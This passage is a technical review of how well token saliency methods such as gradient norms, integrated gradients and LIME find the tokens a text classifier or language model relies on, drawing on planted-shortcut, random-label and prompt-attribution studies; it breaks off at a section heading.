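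Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method in this experiment, including the plain gradient. A classifier that has learned nothing gives much the same output for any input, so deleting tokens barely changes the output, however they are ranked. Deletion scores are therefore meaningful only when the classifier has learned the task, even though a sufficiency of zero would look excellent on its own. Kamp and colleagues suggest that near-zero values could serve as a warning that the classifier hasn't learned the task.

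Their experiment did not test which method ranks best by deletion on a well-trained ModernBERT, so the advantage of gradient norms over LIME in the 2020 results may not hold for that model. Kamp and colleagues also describe work by Heyen and colleagues (2024), who ran LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, another successor to BERT. The explanations of the larger models were more faithful by most measures but no more plausible, and comprehensiveness did not follow the same trend as the other faithfulness measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from July 2026, still concludes that no single measure is sufficient across tasks.

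## Tests in which the important tokens are known

Researchers don't usually know which tokens a classifier relies on, but they can train one whose important tokens are known by planting a shortcut in its training data. Bastings and colleagues designed their test for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut and wants to know which saliency method would reveal it.

### Planting a shortcut

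In one example, Bastings and colleagues added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to BERT's vocabulary and planted them in reviews. If a review contains both, their order decides the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0 because "zeroa" comes first, even though the review sounds positive. A review with only one of the two words keeps its original label.

The procedure has five steps:

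1. Copy random texts from a real data set, insert the new tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule.
2. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the data set 20% larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
3. Train a second classifier of the same design on the original data alone.
4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should label nearly all of them correctly, and the second should do no better than chance.
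5. Score the tokens of these texts with each saliency method and compare the top of the ranking with the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token decides the label, with a different token for each class.
- **Token in context:** the class token decides the label only if a certain other token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens decide the label by their order, as "zeroa" and "onea" do.

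The last two shortcuts imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little without the other words. For these, the researchers also inserted one of the special tokens alone into some original texts without changing the labels, so the classifier couldn't treat a special token by itself as a sign of an altered text.

The tests used three data sets: short film-review excerpts from SST-2, IMDB reviews about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. Combining each data set with three shortcuts and two model designs, BERT and an LSTM, gave 18 classifiers. On texts containing the shortcut, all 18 reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

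These accuracies are good evidence that the planted tokens mattered. The rule assigns labels regardless of what the review says, so in many test texts the other words point to the wrong class. A classifier that is almost always right must follow the planted tokens in those texts. In the remaining texts, the review's own words support the assigned label, so a planted token could be redundant, as "awful" is when "terrible" is present. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

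### Precision@k and mean rank

Precision@k is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of planted tokens, which is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a developer has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so its best possible value is $k$.

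Suppose "awful" and "terrible" were the planted tokens in the made-up review. Integrated gradients ranks both above "slow", so its precision@2 is 1 and its rank is 2. The gradient ranks "slow" first and gives the other two equal scores. However the tie is broken, its precision@2 is 0.5 and its rank is 3, because the developer has to read all three words to find both planted tokens.

### Different winners for BERT and the LSTM

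The tables below give precision@k first for the single token, then for the token in context, and then for the ordered pair. For BERT, integrated gradients uses the mask token as its baseline and explains the logit, and LIME replaces words with the unknown-word token in 3,000 copies of the input.

| BERT | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
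| LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |

The gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, found nearly all the planted tokens. Its lowest score, 0.87, was on the long IMDB reviews. On SST-2 ordered pairs it had a perfect score, while LIME reached 0.78 with its best setting and gradient × input only 0.31. Layer normalisation may explain the low score for gradient × input.

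For the LSTM, integrated gradients starts from a zero baseline, and LIME has the same settings as before.

| LSTM | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
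| Random order | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.06 |

Here gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, and the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

Results on single-token shortcuts don't reliably predict results on harder ones. On IMDB, gradient × input scored 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token but 0.35 when it was a token in context, with the same type of classifier and the same reviews.

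For the LSTM, the gradient norm looks better by mean rank than by precision. It ranked the single Toxicity token first in 37% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 2, so it would usually appear among the top few tokens. For the token in context on IMDB, a reader would have to go down 22 positions on average to find both tokens with the gradient norm and 118 with integrated gradients, although integrated gradients had the higher precision. Integrated gradients often put both tokens at the top, but when it missed one, that token could be very far down.

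The gradient can have a precision of 0.5 even when it is calculated correctly. Deleting either token of a pair disables the shortcut, but the output may respond to small changes in only one of them, and the gradient measures only the response to small changes.

### How much the settings matter

Averaging BERT's gradients instead of taking their norm reduced precision from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46. The L1 and L2 norms performed equally well. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in a study published the same year, found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. Some researchers had dismissed the norm because it has no sign.

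For integrated gradients on BERT, the best baseline depended on the shortcut. These are the results on SST-2 when the method explains the logit:

| Baseline | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Padding was the best baseline for the single token and the worst for the other two shortcuts. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for the single token on Toxicity from 0.70 to 0.28. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. The clearest gains were for the token in context, using the mask baseline and probabilities, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

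LIME needed more than 100 altered copies to reach high precision. For the single token on Toxicity, its precision on BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Precision also depended on the replacement for missing words. For the token in context on SST-2, it was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. This may be because training on the classification task randomly replaced some words with the unknown-word token but never with the mask token. On the LSTM, however, deleting words instead of using the unknown-word token raised precision for the token in context on Toxicity from 0.85 to 0.96.

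Researchers who planted a shortcut know which tokens matter, so they can try every setting and report the best one. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut can't tell which setting is best, so the best figures for LIME and integrated gradients are somewhat better than a developer can expect in ordinary use. The gradient norm has an advantage here on BERT because it has few settings to choose.

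### Planted tokens at the bottom of the ranking

Bastings and colleagues ranked signed scores from most positive to most negative, so the top tokens supported the prediction. Their figures suggest that gradient × input on BERT often gave planted tokens large scores with the wrong sign.

On SST-2, it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of texts, and the mean rank was 17. If $r$ is the average rank in the other 71%, then

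$$0.29 \times 1 + 0.71\, r = 17$$

which gives an $r$ of about 23.5. A random order had a mean rank of 11 on the LSTM's version of these texts, which implies about 21 tokens per text, and BERT's splitting of rare words makes the texts somewhat longer. The missed tokens must therefore have been last or nearly last. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average of about 257, in texts of roughly 240 tokens before BERT's extra splitting.

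If most of these tokens had strongly negative scores, sorting by absolute value would move many of them to the top. The gradient norm is never negative, so part of its lead over gradient × input may come from the way the test sorts scores. The published tables don't include results for absolute values, which would show whether it does. The failure would still be serious for a developer who relies on the signs, because the scores would show the shortcut as evidence against the label it determined.

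### From nonsense words to real shortcuts

All the figures come from one trained copy of each classifier and one run of each method, so the difference between LIME's 0.77 with one replacement token and 0.78 with another may be due to chance. The gap between 1.00 and 0.31 is much less likely to be due to chance, but Bastings and colleagues give no measure of variation for it either. Their data sets were in English with two classes, and they recommend the gradient norm specifically for BERT classifiers that read a single text. A classifier that compares two texts can learn subtler shortcuts, such as predicting agreement whenever the texts share many words, and a ranking of individual tokens may not reveal that rule.

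Another difficulty is that the new tokens' embeddings were trained only on the mixed data, whereas BERT's other embeddings were also pretrained. If the new embeddings were unusually short, layer normalisation could raise their gradient norms. In the earlier example, where normalisation only divides a vector by its length, the vector (3, 4) had a gradient norm of 0.16. The vector (0.3, 0.4) gives the same output, but its gradient norm is 1.6. BERT weakens this effect by adding a position vector before it normalises, and nobody has reported how long the new embeddings were.

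The LSTM's planted tokens were also new, but its gradient norm ranked the single Toxicity token first in only 37% of texts, so newness alone doesn't always put a token first. But the LSTM doesn't normalise its input embeddings as BERT does, so newness alone could still have this effect on BERT. Scoring texts that contain "zeroa" without "onea" would test this directly. If "zeroa" still ranked first, the method might be detecting new tokens as much as the shortcut. The published results cover only texts with complete shortcuts.

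The known tokens can also be ordinary words. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to recognise grammatical gender from sentences that exist in male, female and non-binary versions. The versions differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "her", so only those words can separate the classes. The saliency scores matched these words better when training also updated the embedding layer or rebuilt it from scratch, although this result doesn't show that gradient norms benefit more than other methods. It is also less certain which words matter to the classifier than it is with a planted shortcut. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", a classifier asked for the subject's gender could rely on "she" alone, but the test would still count "her" as important.

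Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) give the closest follow-up to the planted-shortcut test in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They object that earlier tests cover only extreme shortcuts. In the data of Bastings and colleagues, about one training text in six contained the complete shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues put real actors' names into IMDB reviews, one name for each label. Names in only 0.3% of the training reviews were often enough to mislead GPT-2. In a set of four trained models, inserting the name linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified nearly every review with the misleading name.

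To test the saliency methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the shortcut name or a random name in the same place. A good method should give the shortcut name a clearly larger score than the random name. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did, which agrees with the ranking of these methods on BERT. They also introduced a method that traces the output of selected attention components back to the tokens. It separated the names about as well as LIME by one measure, and by another it left a wider gap between their scores than LIME did.

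This supports part of the earlier result with realistic names and a different kind of model, but it leaves out the gradient norm. It also compares one name's scores with another's across reviews, so it doesn't show whether either name would reach the top of a developer's ranking. Eshuijs and colleagues used absolute scores, which avoids the problem of planted tokens getting scores with the wrong sign.

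Developers use settings that these tests don't cover. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language classifiers depend less on shortcuts, computes integrated gradients for the probability of the correct label, takes the L2 norm of each token's scores, and treats the highest-ranked tokens as shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues summed the scores within each token instead, so their poor results for integrated gradients may not apply to DBR. But a high score doesn't show whether a token is a shortcut or a good reason for the prediction. In a film review, "awful" may rank first because the classifier has correctly learned what the word means.

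### Classifiers with nothing to learn

Kamp and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which no token should matter, by assigning labels at random. They used three data sets, each with 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all 20 tokens long. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put different punctuation marks in random orders. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each data set, with different random seeds, and performance stayed at chance level as intended.

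They then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. A method with no preference for position should rank each of the 20 positions first in 5% of texts. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed distribution over positions and this even distribution, pooled over the ten runs. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first number in each cell is for BERT and the second for ModernBERT.

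| Method | "table", "the", full stops | Full stops, commas | Different marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.30, 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, times input | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.31, 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.10 |

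Partition SHAP approximates Shapley values by grouping tokens. The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six comparisons. With ModernBERT, it favoured the first position in sequences of full stops and commas.

Position preferences were weaker on ModernBERT than on BERT for two of the three data sets, but average preferences for particular words or punctuation marks were stronger on all three. On the texts made of "table", "the" and full stops, the plain gradient's distance from an even choice among the three tokens was 0.04 for BERT and 0.30 for ModernBERT. Integrated gradients had fairly weak position preferences but favoured full stops over commas on ModernBERT.

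These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect precision of the gradient norm on BERT. Bastings and colleagues planted their tokens at random positions, so a method that mainly highlighted certain positions would have missed most of them. A strong shortcut probably outweighs a preference for certain positions, so that preference would matter most when no token stands out. The two studies may also have computed different gradient scores. Kamp and colleagues don't state how they reduced a token's slopes to one number, and a mean and a norm can give very different scores.

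Even with random labels, the preferences could come from the classifier rather than from errors in the methods. A classifier that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and its output might change more with the first token than with the tenth. A faithful method should then give the first token a higher score. Kamp and colleagues argue that a preference that came only from the classifier would appear in every method's scores. But methods that measure different quantities can respond differently to the same classifier, which weakens this argument. Stronger evidence would come from replacing the first token in many texts and measuring whether the output changes more than when other tokens are replaced.

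A second experiment used a task that the classifiers could learn, recognising statements about causes and effects. Each text joined three sentences that all contained such a statement or all lacked one, and the researchers tested all six orders of the same three sentences. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence, the highest-scoring token should be in that sentence wherever it stands, and therefore equally often in the first, second and third positions across the six orders. On BERT, the top tokens fell slightly too often in the last sentence, particularly in texts without causal statements. The plain gradient no longer stood out from the other methods. In texts with causal statements, integrated gradients had the strongest position preference on BERT and Partition SHAP had the strongest on ModernBERT, so the ranking of methods from the random sequences doesn't carry over to ordinary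 language.

### Texts joined from different classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses the class labels of sentences to determine where the important tokens should be, without planting any in the text. It joins sentences from different classes into one text, half of them from a target class, and applies a saliency method to explain that class. Positive scores should fall on sentences from the target class, and negative scores on the others. The test uses only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own, since the scores for misclassified sentences may reflect evidence for another class.

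The TextFocus score is the share of the total score that has the right sign for its sentence. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the total sizes of the positive and negative scores in target sentences, and $O^+$ and $O^-$ the same for the other sentences. Each sentence's scores are first divided by its length, so long sentences don't dominate. Then

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + O^-}{T^+ + T^- + O^+ + O^-}$$

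Suppose the target class is "negative" and a text consists of two sentences, "awful terrible slow" with scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and "charming fun" with scores (−0.4, 0.2). The first sentence contributes 1.3/3 = 0.43 with the right sign. The second contributes 0.4/2 = 0.2 with the right sign and 0.2/2 = 0.1 with the wrong sign. The right-signed share of the total is 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews and for tweets labelled with six emotions:

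| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP all scored about 0.5, no better than chance. As a check, the researchers applied integrated gradients to an untrained network, and its score fell to about 0.51. They call integrated gradients the best method overall, although LIME did better on IMDB and the two were close on SST-2. They had compared five baselines for integrated gradients on the same three data sets and kept the best one, the unknown-word token, which may have raised its scores slightly.

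The gradient's poor result doesn't contradict its success with planted shortcuts, because TextFocus requires signed scores. Mariotti and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes instead of taking their norm. The mean also did badly when Bastings and colleagues used it on BERT. A norm would be unsuitable for TextFocus even if it measured influence perfectly. Words in positive and negative sentences can affect the same logit equally strongly, and a norm makes all their scores positive, so the result would be close to 0.5.

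Integrated gradients does well on TextFocus partly because the answer key marks whole sentences rather than individual words. If the classifier relies on "terrible" but a method gives the high score to "film" in the same sentence, TextFocus counts that score as correct, while the planted-shortcut test would count it as a miss. TextFocus also combines the scores of all the words, whereas precision@k depends only on the one or two highest-scoring words. A method can therefore divide the scores correctly between sentences without ranking the decisive token first.

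The sentence labels are approximate. A positive review may criticise the acting, and a faithful method would give some of its words scores that support the negative class. TextFocus counts those scores as errors, so even a perfect method could score below 1.

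## Scoring prompts when a language model is the classifier

The classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled texts, and most have a separate output for each class. A developer can also describe the task in words to a large language model and read the label from its reply. The prompt contains an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, the review and a cue such as "Sentiment:", and the model continues with a word such as "negative".

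Such a model has no logit for the class of negative reviews. It has one for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The usual quantity to explain is therefore the log probability of the label word. If the label $y$ has several tokens, their log probabilities are added, each calculated with the prompt $x$ and the label's earlier tokens in place:

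$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

A developer can also explain the difference between two labels:

$$f(x) = \log P(\text{negative} \mid x) - \log P(\text{positive} \mid x)$$

If each label is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels and $f$ is the difference between two logits. Using this difference also avoids the main objection to explaining a single logit.

### One prompt, three rankings

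Suppose the prompt is "Answer with one word. Review: charming fun. Sentiment: positive. Review: awful plot. Sentiment:". The table gives made-up probabilities for the next word after removing different parts of the prompt.

| Part removed | "negative" | "positive" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Instruction | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Worked example | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
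| "awful" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Each part's leave-one-out score depends on which quantity we explain. The last column below uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum P \log(P/P')$, which measures how much the probabilities $P'$ after the removal differ from the original probabilities $P$. This calculation groups all other words into one outcome.

| Part removed | Fall in log probability of "negative" | Fall in the difference between labels | KL divergence |
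|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.01 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Worked example | 0.18 | −0.92 | 0.13 |
| "awful" | 0.69 | 1.79 | 0.25 |

The instruction ranks first by the log probability of "negative" because without it the model usually writes something other than a label. It makes both labels more likely by the same factor, so it doesn't change the difference between their log probabilities. The worked example's score changes sign when that difference is used, because the example makes "negative" slightly more likely by showing the expected format but raises the probability of "positive" by much more.

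To find out why the model chose "negative" over "positive", a developer should score the tokens by their effect on the difference between the two labels' log probabilities. Scores for one label's log probability also reflect the parts of the prompt that make the model answer with a label at all. Leaving the instruction and examples out of the token ranking makes it easier to read, but would hide an example that biases the answers. With integrated gradients, a developer can keep the instruction unchanged in the baseline, so that the scores add up to the change caused by the rest of the prompt.

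### Explaining more than one word

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compare three quantities that a gradient can explain in a language model. The model's last layer produces a vector $h$, and multiplying $h$ by a matrix $W$ gives the logits. For a direction $v$, the score of token $t$ is

$$\left\| v^\top \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2$$

A token's score is the L2 norm of the gradient of $v \cdot h$, with $v$ held fixed, and takes one backward pass to compute. If $v$ is the row of $W$ for a target word, the score is the usual gradient norm for that word's logit. A second choice for $v$ is the direction in which a small change in $h$ shifts the whole distribution most, measured by KL divergence. A third is the direction of $h$ itself. Lengthening $h$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the distribution sharper, so this score measures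 a token's effect on the model's confidence.

For two labels, $v$ can be the row for "negative" minus the row for "positive", which gives the norm of the gradient of the difference between their logits. Liu and colleagues didn't test this choice, but it fits their formula.

The three scores were tested on next-word prediction, using six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In 10 of 12 model and data set pairs, the best of the three did significantly better in a deletion test than the best of the older methods. The best score was always one of the two that don't use the target word, even though the test measured that word's probability. This may not carry over to classification. In the made-up prompt, for example, the instruction has the largest effect on the whole distribution but none on the choice between the labels.

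### Two verdicts on integrated gradients

Liu and colleagues also conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. In their example, the gradient norm links the predicted word "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the prompt, while integrated gradients attributes the prediction mostly to the first few tokens. They traced this to the path from a zero baseline. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on early tokens, which often attract attention regardless of their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

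Layer normalisation could explain the large gradients near zero. But this is one prompt, and the preference for "Columbia" is based on what seems plausible to a reader.

The deletion test gives broader evidence. It replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measures the average fall in the log probability of the correct next word, so a larger fall is better. These results are for 1,000 story passages in which the model has to predict the last word. Gradient × input here takes the L2 norm of the products.

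| Model | Integrated gradients, zero vectors | Gradient × input, zero vectors | Integrated gradients, padding | Gradient × input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

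The general verdict is stronger than the results support. Integrated gradients did worse on both LLaMA models, whichever replacement the test used. On Qwen2.5 the methods scored about the same, much as they did on BERT with a zero baseline. On Gemma-3 a large gap disappeared when padding tokens replaced the deleted words. In a second test, on translation, integrated gradients was the best method on Gemma-3 4B with zero vectors, at 1.34 against 1.17 for gradient × input, but that lead also disappeared with padding tokens.

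In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion using a different kind of experiment. They use saliency scores to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its internal activity so that it gives better answers. For each of 50 questions, they compute saliency scores for the difference in log probability between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. They then replace the three tokens that most favour each answer with baseline tokens, one group at a time, and record how the model's internal activity changes. The main direction of these changes across the questions gives the steering vector.

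Each way of choosing the tokens was evaluated by steering Llama-3.1-8B and then measuring its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which cover truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given passage.

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
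| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Integrated gradients has the highest average, though SmoothGrad is slightly ahead on FaithEval. Even randomly chosen tokens improve the average, so accuracy after steering only indirectly measures whether the scores were right. Nguyen and colleagues checked the scores more directly on TruthfulQA. Removing the tokens that integrated gradients scored most negative increased the model's preference for the better answer, and removing the most positive ones reduced it. They didn't report this check for the other gradient methods.

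The two studies differ in almost every setting:

| | Liu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Next word in stories and translations | Multiple-choice answers |
| Quantity explained | Logit of the correct word | Difference in log probability between two answers |
| Baseline | Zero vectors | A neutral input, such as zero vectors or masks |
| Steps | 20 | 5 |
| Score per token | L2 norm, without a sign | Sum, with a sign |
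| Measure of success | Fall in log probability after deletion | Accuracy after steering |

Their plain gradients probably differ too. Nguyen and colleagues can't have used a norm, because they need signed scores to separate tokens that favour one answer from those that favour the other. If they summed the slopes, their plain gradient ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, which did badly in the planted-shortcut tests on BERT. So they may have shown only that integrated gradients beats a weak version of the gradient.

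The results are therefore compatible, because integrated gradients can supply useful signs for steering and still rank tokens worse than a gradient norm in a deletion test. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, although its task is less like classification than the multiple-choice questions are. Neither study shows which method best ranks the tokens of a prompt that asks for a label.

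Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence for explaining the difference rather than the log probability of a single answer, though only for steering. When they used the single log probability instead, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 47.4% to 45.3% for Llama and from 59.9% to 57.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Adding curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to correct the gradient by adding second-order terms. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. The score of token $i$ is

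$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target word's log probability with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. $M_i$ is larger when more attention flows from the token to the prediction. The scores have no sign, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

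Pramanik and colleagues argue that curvature reveals influence where the gradient vanishes. This is true of $x^2$ at zero, where the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 2. But their own example of a saturated function, $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, doesn't support the argument. At $z = -10$, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005.

Curvature doesn't help with the made-up review either, and "slow" would still rank first. The capped term is flat around "awful terrible slow", so $S_i$ is zero for both strong words, "awful" and "terrible". $I_i$ is also zero for them, because masking one leaves the other in place.

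The reported results are very strong, but they come from HETA's developers and concern text generation. In one test on GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of how far the output shifts when the input is altered according to the saliency scores, and the next best method scored 2.05. This test may favour HETA because $I_i$ also measures a shift in output after masking.

Another test joins a story passage to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. It subtracts the story's total score from the total score of the relevant science tokens. Because all the scores add up to 1, the result shouldn't exceed 1, yet the published values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. The language models GPT-4o and GPT-5 selected the relevant tokens, so the test is better evidence of plausibility than of what the tested model used. HETA also takes more time and memory than simpler methods. On a model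 with 70 billion parameters, the second-order terms were calculated in only the last six layers.

### Splitting the forward pass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's internal vectors among the input tokens, so it needs no gradients or baselines. At the start, each vector belongs entirely to its own token. The method then follows these parts through the network while holding the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation fixed, much as Ali and colleagues did for gradient × input. At the end, the parts add up exactly to the logit.

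The difficult step is dividing a neuron's output among the tokens when the neuron responds non-linearly to the sum of its inputs. DePass applies a softmax to the tokens' contributions to that sum, which gives a share even to tokens that contribute nothing. If one token in a 100-token prompt adds 2 to a neuron's input and the others add 0, that token gets $e^2/(e^2 + 99)$, or about 7%, of the neuron's output. The shares can therefore add up exactly to the neuron's output and still misrepresent what each token contributed.

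Hong and colleagues tested their own method on next-word tasks, such as completing "Audible.com is owned by". On Llama-2-13B, it had clearly better comprehensiveness than integrated gradients, gradient × input and attention scores. Sufficiency was similar for all the methods.

They also used it to find misleading tokens in a prompt. They explained an internal signal of untruthfulness instead of an output word, then masked the tokens that contributed most to that signal. When the prompt contained misleading information, Llama-2-7B completed 10% of factual statements correctly. Masking raised this to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. On multiple-choice questions, however, the earlier method did better on both Qwen2 models, scoring 60% to 52% on one and 68% to 65% on the other.

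### Models without access to weights

Gradients and integrated gradients need access to the model's internals, but many language models are available only through a service that returns text, sometimes with log probabilities. If the service returns the probability of each label, leave-one-out and LIME work as they do for any other classifier.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use log probabilities to avoid choosing a stand-in for the missing word. They compare the response's probability under the actual prompt with its average over every token that could occupy the same position:

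$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)\; P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the response and $v$ a token from the vocabulary. The weights are the model's own probabilities, so tokens that fit the context count more.

Suppose only three words fit the position of "awful", and the label "negative" has these probabilities:

| Word | Weight | Probability of "negative" |
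|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| great | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.295, so "awful" scores $\log(0.60/0.295)$, or 0.71. A score below zero means the response would be more likely on average if the word were unknown. Redundancy remains a problem, because a second insult in the review would keep the average high and the score low.

Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to seven prompts and eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Words that mark the prompt's format, such as "Question", often scored high. In one prompt, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score on Llama-3.2-1B, which had given a garbled answer. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer. The replacement is a useful check of one score, but seven prompts are too few to show how reliable the method is.

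It also needs more access than many services give, because it uses token probabilities for the prompt as well as the response. A direct calculation scores the prompt once for every vocabulary token at every position.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. The method replaces a token with words whose embeddings are close to its own, samples many answers to the original and altered prompts, and turns the answers into vectors to compare their meanings. A token scores high if the two sets of answers differ by more than the random variation within each set. In a request for legal advice, for example, a high score for a person's name would suggest that the model relies on something irrelevant.

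Because the replacements are so similar to the original, a word that decides the label can score close to zero. Rauba and colleagues argue that benchmark comparisons with other methods don't suit their task, and they rely on illustrative examples and on varying the method's settings.

For classification, a developer can count how often each label appears, without comparing the meanings of answers. But with 50 tokens, three replacements for each and 100 answers per prompt, the model still has to produce 15,000 answers in addition to those for the original prompt. Even then, if about 60% of the answers to each prompt are "negative", the difference in that share between two prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

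## What developers can find with token rankings

Developers use token rankings to check whether a classifier relies on a shortcut they already suspect, to discover shortcuts nobody has thought of, and to predict what the classifier will do with new text. The evidence that rankings help is strongest for checking a suspected shortcut and weakest for predicting outputs.

### Checking a suspected shortcut

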